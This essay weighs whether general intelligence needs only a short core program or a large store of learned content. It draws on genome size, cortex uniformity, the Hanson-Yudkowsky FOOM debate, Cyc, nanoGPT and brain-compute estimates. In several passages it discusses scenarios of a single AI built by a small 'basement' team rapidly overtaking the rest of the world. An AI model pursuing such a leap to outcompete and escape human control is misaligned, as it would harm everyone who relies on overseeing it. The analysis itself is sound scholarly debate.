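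This weakens the genome argument less than it may seem to. Evolution can build up a complicated design only in what parents copy accurately to their offspring, which is mostly DNA. An AI engineer also needs only the result of an embryo's growth, not a simulation of it. That result, perhaps a network with a certain layout and a rule for learning, could have a much shorter description than the process that produces it in an animal. The description could also be longer, if evolution's compact tricks work only in living tissue. So the genome is a fair measure of how much design evolution had to find, but a poor guide to how many lines of code a programmer would have to write.

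### One learning method in the cortex

Byrnes is more specific and places the simple part in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. He thinks the whole sheet is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is basically the secret of human intelligence. If he is right, the genome has to specify the unit only once, along with instructions for laying out copies and connecting them to the rest of the brain. He takes the cortex as proof that there is a powerful learning method AI researchers have not yet discovered.

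The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that its structure looks much the same everywhere. The best-known test of the idea, which Cannell recounts, is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed cells tuned to visual features, much like those in the visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. The evidence from people is similar. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans by Thaler and colleagues in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex. Others have learned a crude kind of sight from a device that presents images as sensations on the tongue.

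The map of the cortex is evidence against uniformity. A century ago, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into areas that look different under a microscope, and these areas have the same locations and functions in person after person. A uniform learner could produce some of this regularity, because the nerves from the eyes always arrive at the same spot, but uniformity alone would not explain why the areas differ in their cells and layers. The ferrets' rewired cortex also supported poorer vision than normal visual cortex does. The crude surgery could be the cause, as Cannell suggests, but built-in differences between the two areas would have the same effect. The experiment also swapped one sense for another, so it did not test whether tissue that normally handles sound could learn to plan a journey.

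The genomic bottleneck alone doesn't show how much an animal has to learn. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who introduced the term, argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that animals can learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. A foal, for example, stands within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Compact wiring rules can evidently encode a good deal of skill, so a small genome is compatible with a brain that knows a lot at birth.

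Cannell and Byrnes both believe in a general learning method, but they disagree about whether anyone has found it. Cannell, writing early in the deep-learning boom, noted that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when trained on similar data, and he took the success of neural networks as support for his view. Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm is very different from the ones in use. Cannell's observation is a problem for both of them, because if many algorithms develop the same features, finding those features in the cortex does little to show which algorithm the brain uses or that it is special.

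Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories about what its layers do contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models. This fits his claim that the method is undiscovered, but it also means that nobody knows how simple the method is. The genome doesn't have to encode each of 100 million copies of a repeated pattern separately, but the pattern itself could still be intricate. The cortex also works with other structures, including the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which may contain some of the design.

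### A bundle of specialised programs

Evolutionary psychologists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same brain. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that evolution filled it with specialised programs for things like spatial relations, emotional expressions and the movement of objects. His iron law is that a program which makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others, because the world is vastly larger than any brain, and a program small enough to fit in one must ignore nearly everything and rely on assumptions that hold only for its own subject. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm to discover, and that intelligence grows by adding more and different programs. Steven Pinker, who belongs to the same school, predicted that there would be no "wonder algorithm".

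On this account, much of the difficulty is getting the programs to work together. They store information in different formats, so the brain needs ways to translate between them. It also needs ways to select which program to use in a given situation and which should take priority when two conflict. Tooby learned about such conflicts halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his fear of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety.

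The size of the genome doesn't show whether Tooby or Byrnes is right. If the brain's design took up ten megabytes, it could consist of one large learning system or a thousand separate programs of ten kilobytes each. Both designs would be short, but a research team would find it much harder to discover a thousand unrelated programs than a single method and its supporting parts.

Human achievements are better evidence. Byrnes points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control will get noticeably better within a few hours, without a new evolved program for it. Tooby could answer that people handle new tasks by recombining old programs. They probably do, but then the brain needs a general ability to choose and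 combine programs for subjects that none of them evolved to deal with.

The iron law is also weaker than it sounds if specialized programs can be learned. A program specialized in chess openings may be useless for judging wine, but the same brain can acquire both skills, and a general learning method would only need to produce such programs as needed. Tooby's argument gives good reason to doubt that one fixed set of rules for thinking works everywhere, but it is much less persuasive against a single method of learning.

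Even the standard examples of a specialised program can be hard to classify. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) discusses the brain region that recognises faces, which looks like a tool for one ancestral task. Based on the problems patients have after damage to this region, the psychologist Susan Carey suggested that it also handles other kinds of very fine visual expertise. It could be a program for recognising faces that people also use for other things, or a program for visual expertise that gets most of its practice on faces.

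### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no machine will have human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Their conclusion follows if they are right that the brain is a complex system, that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to predict them, and that modelling the brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence.

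Rapaport (2023), an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, examines Landgrebe and Smith's argument step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. In Landgrebe and Smith's book, a system is complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and a model that averages over it loses essential information. Turbulent water is among the simplest examples. They say any approximate model of such a system will drift away from reality exponentially fast.

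Rapaport's main reply is that an AI doesn't need to model the brain. He quotes a paraphrase of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want simulation. There is also no generic brain to copy. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine that got anywhere within that range, by any method, would count as human-level.

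Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith don't prove impossibility. They repeatedly say that no existing mathematics can model the brain, then conclude that none ever could. To rule out future mathematics, they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable by any program. He adds that engineers build steam engines and computers even though Landgrebe and Smith count both as beyond exact modelling.

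The exponential drift is less damaging than it sounds, even for someone who wants to copy a brain. A weather simulation soon stops matching the real weather because tiny errors grow, but its weather stays realistic. A simulated brain might likewise soon have different thoughts from the original without being any less intelligent. People also manage with imperfect predictions. Rapaport notes that human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer.

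Part of the book's case is also out of date. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models still make mistakes, but they now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their makers did not need a model of the brain to build them. The book's third premise, if true, would rule out a short program, because an accurate model of one person's brain would be enormous. Rapaport's reply removes that obstacle, but it gives no positive reason to think the program is short.

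### Chimpanzees and the last step to humans

Yudkowsky's other argument from biology starts from the small difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lines separated about five million years ago, by his figure, and share 95 percent of their DNA. Brain scans show nearly all the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. Yet only humans have developed civilisation and science. He argued in the debate with Hanson that a small change in architecture must therefore have made a huge difference in ability.

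Yudkowsky called the change small because evolution works slowly. In a stable population, two parents leave on average two offspring who reproduce. If they have sixteen children, natural selection cuts those to two, which amounts to three bits of selection per generation. He mentioned one calculated bound of about one bit per generation, and another argument that allows a faster rate. At twenty years per generation, five million years is 250,000 generations. One bit in each makes about 31 kilobytes, and three bits make about 94. These figures are very rough, but even at ten times the higher rate, selection could have added less than a megabyte of new design, including any changes related to teeth, disease and upright walking.

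Complex machinery also has to spread piece by piece. If a new device in the brain needed ten genes, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution can't favour a device that almost nobody has in working order. Yudkowsky infers that all healthy people have the same basic architecture, and that five million years was too short for any major new machinery. Evolution could, however, quickly adjust and enlarge existing parts.

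Hanson agreed that something happened, but he thought the obvious explanation was culture. Once people had language, each generation could build on earlier discoveries, which no other species could do on a similar scale. On this view, an individual human is not that much cleverer than a chimpanzee, and the enormous gap in achievement comes from about a million years of accumulated discoveries. Hanson thought many chimpanzees could do useful work if they were willing to take instructions, but most animals are impossible to domesticate, and a chimpanzee that performs well for a few hours may go wild and smash everything the following week.

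Yudkowsky replied with the case of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers trying to teach language to his mother. Kanzi picked up a surprising amount just by watching, but he never learned to do science. This is fairly good evidence that exposure to human culture isn't enough, and that the brain has to be able to absorb it. Hanson could accept that, since he allowed that an architectural change may have made language and culture possible. He wanted to know how many more such changes there are.

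The two readings lead to different expectations about machines. If a modest change in design can by itself multiply what a mind can do, a research group might make another such change and produce an AI that far surpasses everyone else, as humans surpassed chimpanzees. If the change mattered because it allowed people to share knowledge, its effect may be impossible to repeat, because people already share knowledge and a machine can learn from what they have written. Hanson imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest. He expected the rest of the world to outcompete them easily because it has far more to build on. More generally, he thinks that minds, like cities, grow mainly by accumulating content.

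The historical record supports each reading in part. Humans with language lived for a very long time without farming or writing, as one would expect if achievement depends on slow accumulation. But accumulation doesn't explain why Kanzi stopped where he did. Yudkowsky also observed that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, although he put the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Cooperation among smaller brains cannot make up for whatever the extra brain tissue does.

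The comparison is more seriously limited as evidence for a simple core because it covers only the last evolutionary step. Yudkowsky called human intelligence the last layer of icing on the cake, but a programmer would also have to build everything that came before it. What humans share with chimpanzees, including sight, memory, movement and most of the machinery of learning, took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If human brains are mainly enlarged ape brains, then apes already had the core, and the small size of the final change doesn't show how complicated that core is.

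### How many insights are missing

Yudkowsky himself once emphasised how complex intelligence is. In his 2002 paper, he wrote that the proper subject of AI was the vast store of complexity that separates a human from an amoeba, and he described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He divided a mind into five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and compared its parts to organs such as the heart, without which the whole body stops working. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything, and quoted Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides in support. He advised assuming that the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks.

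Nine years later, in the debate with Hanson, he based his guess of about ten missing insights partly on a look through *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences*. The change in tone is clearest in his use of the fact that each side of the cortex has 52 distinct areas. He cited it in 2002 to help show how complex intelligence is, and in 2011 to help show that the brain doesn't look all that complicated.

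The two positions are closer than they seem. Ten large principles are still a set, and Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a single essence of intelligence on both occasions. Later in the 2011 debate he said that "you just need one or two", but he was answering a different question. Hanson had said that a box in a basement would need a great many powerful architectural advantages to beat the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky thought that one or two could be enough, as they had been for early humans. A team could need ten insights to build a mind, but only one or two that its rivals lacked to beat them.

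None of these numbers follows from the genome or the chimpanzee comparison, because there is no way to convert megabytes into a number of insights. Hanson's doubts came from the history of innovation, including cases like Engelbart's, and from his own nine years as an AI researcher, when he saw supposedly new architectures repeatedly reuse old concepts. That experience is more direct evidence about AI research than the size of the genome is, but it comes from a period when nobody had come near a general system.

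Even a very short design may take an extremely long time to find. Natural selection is a simple process, as Yudkowsky said, and it took billions of years to produce a human brain. Researchers can search far more intelligently because they can plan ahead and change several parts at once. But a design's shortness doesn't help them if they have no idea where to look, because trying every short program in turn would take far too long, as the running time of AIXItl showed.

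Byrnes uses this gap to defend the idea of an undiscovered method against the objection that somebody would have found it by now. He admits that valuable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they become possible, but he gives examples that did, such as wheels on suitcases. A commenter on his essay argues that even a team with the right basic idea might need years to make it work. The core of a modern language model would fit in a guide of about thirty pages, the commenter says, yet today's systems took many years of research, and the brain looks more complicated. Byrnes expects the remaining work to go quickly once people understand the brain's method in outline, because neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details. He guesses that finding the method will probably take 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody really knows.

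## Whether ability comes from the program or from what it has learned

Even if someone found the brain's learning method and it turned out to be short, a machine running it would start out knowing nothing, and people disagree about how much that would hold it back. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) sided with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a good enough architecture would soon acquire the knowledge.

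### A better city in the desert

In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared the brain to New York, which he called powerful because it has "lots and lots of stuff in it". The city isn't especially well designed, and some of its roads and subways may be in the wrong place. He predicted that if planners built a city in the desert with everything in the right place and invited the world to move in, few people would come, since a city is good mainly because many people are already there doing many specific things. He argued that a mind likewise needs a big stock of facts, routines and strategies, and that its overall design matters much less.

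Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) makes fun of the opposite view. By his figures, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 without the buildings, although the city's organisation mostly dates from the age of horses and typewriters and nobody fully understands why it works so well. He imagines geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one, and spend the proceeds on better theories and eventually on a war machine that enslaves everybody else. Nobody worries about this because nobody believes such a theory exists. Cities improve as people get many details right, and Hanson thinks minds improve the same way because their parts depend on one another just as intricately.

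The comparison fails because knowledge can be copied. The desert city stays empty because people want to be near other people, and anyone who moves there has to leave New York. A machine can copy a library without removing anything from it. If the planners could duplicate eight million New Yorkers, along with their jobs and friendships, the better street plan might start to matter. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to run a good laboratory, because a machine can't simply download it.

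Hanson also cited research on innovation, which he said finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Ideas that help with a very wide range of tasks are rare, and like Engelbart's they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so a single idea that greatly improved it would help with about as wide a range of tasks as any idea could. Yudkowsky gave the invention of science as an example of a powerful general insight. Hanson replied that science needed enough people in contact with one another, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change for it to work.

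### Something has to produce the content

Yudkowsky's answer was that the right architecture generates content. Natural selection took millions of years to build up useful behaviour in genes, and then one species began producing comparable amounts in hours. Chimpanzees do have skills that people lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but there is no branch of science in which that experience puts them ahead. (Hanson's reply, as before, was that humans had language and could pass on what they learned.)

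Arithmetic is an example of how a design can generate knowledge instead of storing it. A calculator could store the answer to every sum of two numbers below a thousand, which would take a million entries. A program that knows how to add digits and carry needs only a few lines, and it can also add larger numbers. Yudkowsky had used a similar example in his essay *Artificial Addition*, in which engineers who don't understand addition try to build a calculator by typing in more and more sums. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with the point. The question is how much of a mind's knowledge rules can generate, as they do for addition, and how much it has to learn item by item, like the street names of New York.

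Yudkowsky also pointed to speed. His laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about two hundred for a neuron. If a machine could run the brain's method a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Hanson replied that every other team would have fast computers too, so speed might help machines in general overtake people but wouldn't help one machine overtake the rest.

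Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about inherited knowledge than the slogans suggest. Hanson said that a box in a basement asked to rediscover the entire world would stay far behind unless it could somehow inherit what people know. Yudkowsky expected his AI to inherit that knowledge by reading the Internet and absorbing whatever it found interesting. Neither expected a machine to work out chemistry on its own, but they disagreed about whether it could learn quickly by reading.

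Hanson and Yudkowsky also used "architecture" somewhat differently. Hanson granted that a head could hold far more powerful contents than any human head does. He said he would call most of that content, while Yudkowsky might call it architecture, but that an architecture made of a million little pieces is more or less content anyway. Summing up the debate afterwards, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If there are a few large ones, a small team might find one and leap ahead, but if there are a million small ones, no team will find more than a small fraction of them.

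### Cyc

Lenat spent most of his career on Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. It was the most determined attempt to build a mind out of knowledge. He had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules of thumb. Eurisko improved for a while and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and he started Cyc in 1984.

Lenat (1995) gives examples of the statements his team typed in, and he wanted a million more like them. One is that nobody eats while asleep. Another is that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart isn't. A third is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Not even children's encyclopedias contain such statements, because telling them to another person would be confusing or insulting.

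Cyc stores each statement in a formal language and uses a program called an inference engine to draw conclusions. From "countries have borders" and "Andorra is a country", it can work out that Andorra has borders, and it can chain many such steps. According to the summary of Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, Lenat expected that once people had entered enough facts by hand, the system would begin learning for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

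Statements in ordinary English are hard to store in a form that a computer can use quickly. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they don't share one mother. A logic that can express everything people say in English makes the inference engine much too slow, so most such systems use a simpler, faster logic. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc's developers found ways around this trade-off. If so, Cyc needed some clever design, even though design was supposed to matter less than people thought. Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha had insisted in 1993 that they changed the code only when new content required it.

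In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total at 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about sixty rules per person per working day. The 2,000 person-years are close to the 3,000 that Turing estimated it would take to write an adult mind by hand.

Cyc did find some paying work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing. It learned from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. For each new customer, the company interviewed experts and read documents to add the knowledge Cyc lacked. The independent learning Lenat had promised never came, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

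In 2008 Hanson backed Cyc, though he didn't think it was close to human-level AI, since it held such a small fraction of common sense. He thought no other source of knowledge came near it in size and scope, and that if Lenat was even roughly right about the value of knowing a lot, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Yudkowsky called most of that knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a supposed AI with a random string to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would keep only a little arithmetic and logic, because labelling a symbol "Paris" doesn't give a program any knowledge of Paris. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

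Hanson's reply looks better now than when he made it. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number. If somebody shuffled those numbers before training, the model would learn just as much, though people would need the key to talk to it. So arbitrary symbols are not a fatal problem. Cyc's more likely weakness is that its symbols had too few connections to each other or to anything outside the system.

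Yudkowsky was right on the practical question. The companies that build today's leading AI systems did not need Cyc's knowledge, and by 2011 Hanson had already allowed that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format. Lenat's belief that a machine needs an enormous stock of everyday knowledge has held up much better than his method of supplying it. His main mistake was thinking that a system had to know a great deal before it could learn by reading. A language model starts from random numbers and learns nearly everything by reading.

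Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that someone still has to do the job Lenat took on, which was getting machines to represent and reason about common sense. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. That error from 2023 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Their other complaint holds up better. Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of each fact, which people who want to audit a decision may value even if a language model is right more often.

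### A short program and a very large library

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, writes the shortest working versions of language models he can as a side project. His nanoGPT has two main files of about 300 lines each, one that describes the network and one that trains it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days on eight data-centre chips. It relies on a large library of ready-made mathematical routines, so one could object that most of the code is in the library. Karpathy more or less answered that objection in February 2026 with microgpt, which is about 200 lines of ordinary Python and uses no such library. It is far too slow for serious work, but it includes every essential step of training.

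Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is convenient to compare with this code because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In a sample of English, Meta found that a token averages 3.94 characters. The rough sizes below assume forty characters per line of code and one byte per character.

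| Part | Size | Multiple of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Code: 600 lines, as in nanoGPT | 24 kilobytes | 1 |
| Weights: 405 billion, at two bytes each | 810 gigabytes | 34 million |
| Training text: 15.6 trillion tokens | about 61 terabytes | 2.6 billion |

The first row favors the simple-core hypothesis by understating how much code is needed. Meta did not use nanoGPT, and it takes a lot of extra software to keep thousands of chips working together without losing the results when one fails. But even a million lines of code would take up only 40 megabytes, and the weights would still be about 20,000 times larger.

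Yudkowsky's supporters can point to the first row. Nothing in those 600 lines is about peanut butter, Sweden or insider dealing, yet the same program learns about all three, along with French and chemistry. 2,000 person-years of typing could not achieve this. Hanson's supporters can point to the third row, because the text is a large part of what civilisation has written down, which is the kind of inheritance he said a machine would need. Karpathy's microgpt comes with a training text of about 32,000 first names, and after training it can only invent plausible new names.

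Both sides describe the same result correctly, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between the program and what it has learned. In 2008 an enormous amount of human writing was already online, but no program could learn well enough to do much with it. Today's programs can, but they would be useless without that writing.

For the basement scenario, it matters more who can get each part. Anyone can read the published methods, and much of the text is on the open Internet. Sixty-one terabytes would fit on three large hard drives. Hanson is right that the ability depends on a huge inheritance, but a small team can get most of that inheritance too, so it is less of an obstacle than his desert city suggests. Processing all that text is a separate problem and costs much more than getting it.

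### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger called 1a3orn went through about 700 pages of the debate to see whose predictions had done better. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. The post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, gives Hanson a slightly better record.

Yudkowsky gets the point for Cyc, and a smaller one for thinking that ordinary AI would probably arrive before brain emulation. Hanson gets three points, and the first two are about whether AIs could share their progress. Yudkowsky had concluded from the AI projects of 2008, each with its own design, that it would be hard for AIs to exchange what they had learned or improvements to their methods. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam, which would make sharing easy. Most of the field has since settled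 on neural networks, and largely on one type called the transformer, so an improvement made for language often helps with speech or images. Hanson's third point is for giving more weight to computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more, and 1a3orn thinks anyone who believed him would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used for training runs doubled every six months.

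1a3orn declined to judge whether human content matters. Yudkowsky had claimed a win in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without training on human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. Against Yudkowsky, 1a3orn pointed out that the most general systems of 2023 were trained on a significant fraction of everything people had written. Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for the data, more than it credited for the architecture.

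Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with part of this in the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He sided with Hanson on human content, because the systems behind the current excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts. But he sided with Yudkowsky on the exchange of learned content, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw the old ones away. The only results he considered already unambiguous were Yudkowsky's advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson's on the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

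Christiano has the stronger argument about exchanging learned content, at least if that means copying knowledge directly from one network to another. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both began as copies of the same partly trained network. Two models trained separately store what they know in incompatible ways, much as Yudkowsky predicted. It is easier to have one model write out examples and train the other on them, which is much like how people pass on knowledge.

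The scorecard doesn't settle how many insights separate today's AI from a general mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which sounds like Hanson's account of innovation. But a commenter under the post bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with extremely simple code and at most two new ideas. The first working version of anything tends to be full of clumsy fixes that prove unnecessary. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, a fairly simple network with very broad abilities, was closer to his expectations than to Hanson's. 1a3orn searched the debate but found no clear prediction of that kind.

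### Taking the knowledge out

In June 2025 Karpathy proposed that a language model might keep its way of thinking without most of the facts it has learned. This "cognitive core" would have a few billion weights and give up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in return for ability. It would run all the time on a personal computer and look up facts as needed. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he suggested that memorised knowledge may even hold models back, because they rely on it when they should be thinking. He also said that most text on the Internet is rubbish, and that large models use much of their capacity to store it. He guessed that in twenty years a core of about a billion weights could be enough for a good conversation.

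There is some evidence that facts can be stored outside the network. In 2021 DeepMind described RETRO, a system that searches a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it is processing and gives them to the network as extra input. With about 7 billion weights, it did roughly as well as models 25 times larger at predicting a varied collection of texts. That is a good result for looking things up, but predicting text takes both knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the smaller network could reason.

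In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which it had trained on worked examples from its much larger model R1. The small model solved 28.9 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, while GPT-4o, a leading general chatbot of the previous year, solved 9.3 percent. On graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, the small model scored 33.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 49.9, where guessing would score 25. Skill at long chains of reasoning evidently takes many fewer weights than scientific knowledge does. The small model had no science library to consult, so the science test doesn't show how much of the gap a library would have closed.

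Some of the gap would probably remain, because looking something up requires knowing that it exists and recognising it when it appears. A person who has never studied chemistry wouldn't quickly become a chemist if given a chemistry library. Lenat's view that knowledge makes learning faster also applies here. Karpathy's proposal allows for this, since his core would still know a fair amount.

A core with a billion weights would also be much less simple than it sounds. At two bytes each, the weights would take up two gigabytes, more than 80,000 times the size of nanoGPT's code and about 24 times the size of the useful part of the human genome. Almost all of the core would still be learned content, but it would be ways to break up a problem or check an answer instead of dates and capitals. Much of what a model learns from human writing is how people think, though the argument between Hanson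 and Yudkowsky often treats content as only facts. A small model that learns this from a large one has still learned it indirectly from people.

François Chollet, who argued against the intelligence explosion in 2017, has proposed something closer to a short program for general intelligence. Part of a Y Combinator podcast episode with him discussed whether artificial general intelligence could fit in 10,000 lines of code. According to a summary of the episode by Summify, he thinks it might not need billions of weights and could be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base. At forty characters a line, 10,000 lines would be 400 kilobytes. His company Ndea is trying to build such a system. In the design that The Decoder describes, the system assembles a small program for each new problem from a library of reusable parts, and adds useful new parts to the library as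 it discovers them.

Chollet's version partly agrees with each side, because it accepts the simple-core hypothesis but keeps the large library of knowledge. If people have to fill that library, Ndea may run into the same trouble as Cyc. If the system can fill most of it from its own experience, the code would be generating its content, as Yudkowsky said the right architecture would. Chollet's estimate of 10,000 lines is a guess about something nobody has built, and it has no more evidence behind it than Yudkowsky's ten insights.

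### Learning without the library

A system that became highly capable across many fields without learning from a large body of human writing would help distinguish the two views. Game-playing systems have come closest so far, with mixed results. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the complicated war game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating 971,000 games between people, which *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* calculates as about 18.5 years of continuous play. OpenAI's system for Dota 2, another complicated game, began with random play and learned by playing against itself, so 1a3orn is mistaken in saying that it also needed human data to get started. Its programmers did help it by rewarding intermediate achievements as well as victory. It still learned only one game, in a simulator that could run as many matches as needed.

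A second DeepSeek experiment comes nearer to general reasoning. To make a model called R1-Zero, the company started with a network already trained on trillions of words. It then trained the network on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers but providing no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model had found useful methods by trial and error, as Yudkowsky would expect of a good learner. Hanson could reply that it found them only after learning from a vast amount of text, and that mathematics is unusual because a machine can check answers without running experiments in the physical world.

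By their early teens, children have heard something like 100 million words, while Llama 3.1 was trained on about a hundred thousand times as many. Children also get sight, touch and whatever the genome builds in, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it is good evidence that learning methods that need much less text are possible. If a short program trained on only as many words as a child hears could match the best language models, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's position. He could still reply that 100 million words from other people are an inheritance too, and that a child who grows up without them does not become a scientist.

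## How much computing power a superhuman system would need

If a better learning method can learn from as few words as a child hears, it may also need much less computing power than a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train a human-level AI from random settings and run it at human speed. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

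### The arithmetic of one graphics card

Byrnes's baseline is GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. His reference card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does a little under 10¹⁴ operations a second by his figures. If that is rounded up to 10¹⁴, one card would need more than six years to do the computation, and about 165 cards could do it in two weeks.

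Byrnes says that training on a single card might take "many months". That fits a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which a 4090 approaches only with very low-precision arithmetic. But he thinks researchers will use perhaps ten H100s, the data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, each of which does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten of them would do 2 × 10²² operations in 23 days at full speed, or in about seven weeks at half speed, which is more realistic. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $11,000 to $22,000. So the single card is an exaggeration by his own numbers, though ten H100s would still fit in a basement.

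Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is one of the largest published estimates and 25,000 times Byrnes's budget.

### Counting the brain's operations

Byrnes defends the graphics card in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying three numbers:

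- the number of synapses, which Carlsmith put at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵;
- the number of signals, or spikes, that pass through each synapse per second, which he put at 0.1 to 1;
- the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, which he put at 1 to 100.

The uncertainties multiply, so the estimates span four orders of magnitude, from 10¹³ operations a second with the three low figures to 10¹⁷ with the three high ones. The third figure, operations per spike, is the hardest to estimate. Anatomists can count synapses in a tissue sample, but working out how many operations a spike is worth would require knowing which parts of the cell's chemistry matter for thinking.

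Byrnes chooses figures near the low end. He thinks 10¹⁵ synapses is too many, partly because that figure assumes every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1. He also thinks one operation per spike is plenty, because under one theory he finds plausible, these cells do little more than simple logic, such as checking whether two signals arrive together.

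Byrnes then reduces the estimate by another large factor, perhaps 100, because he expects that running the brain's method directly on a chip would take less computing power than simulating neurons. He says he is stating this factor without justification, but one of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Looser emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so the faithful one needed about 120 times the clock speed. However, the people who wrote the looser emulators knew what the console was computing, and nobody knows that about the cortex.

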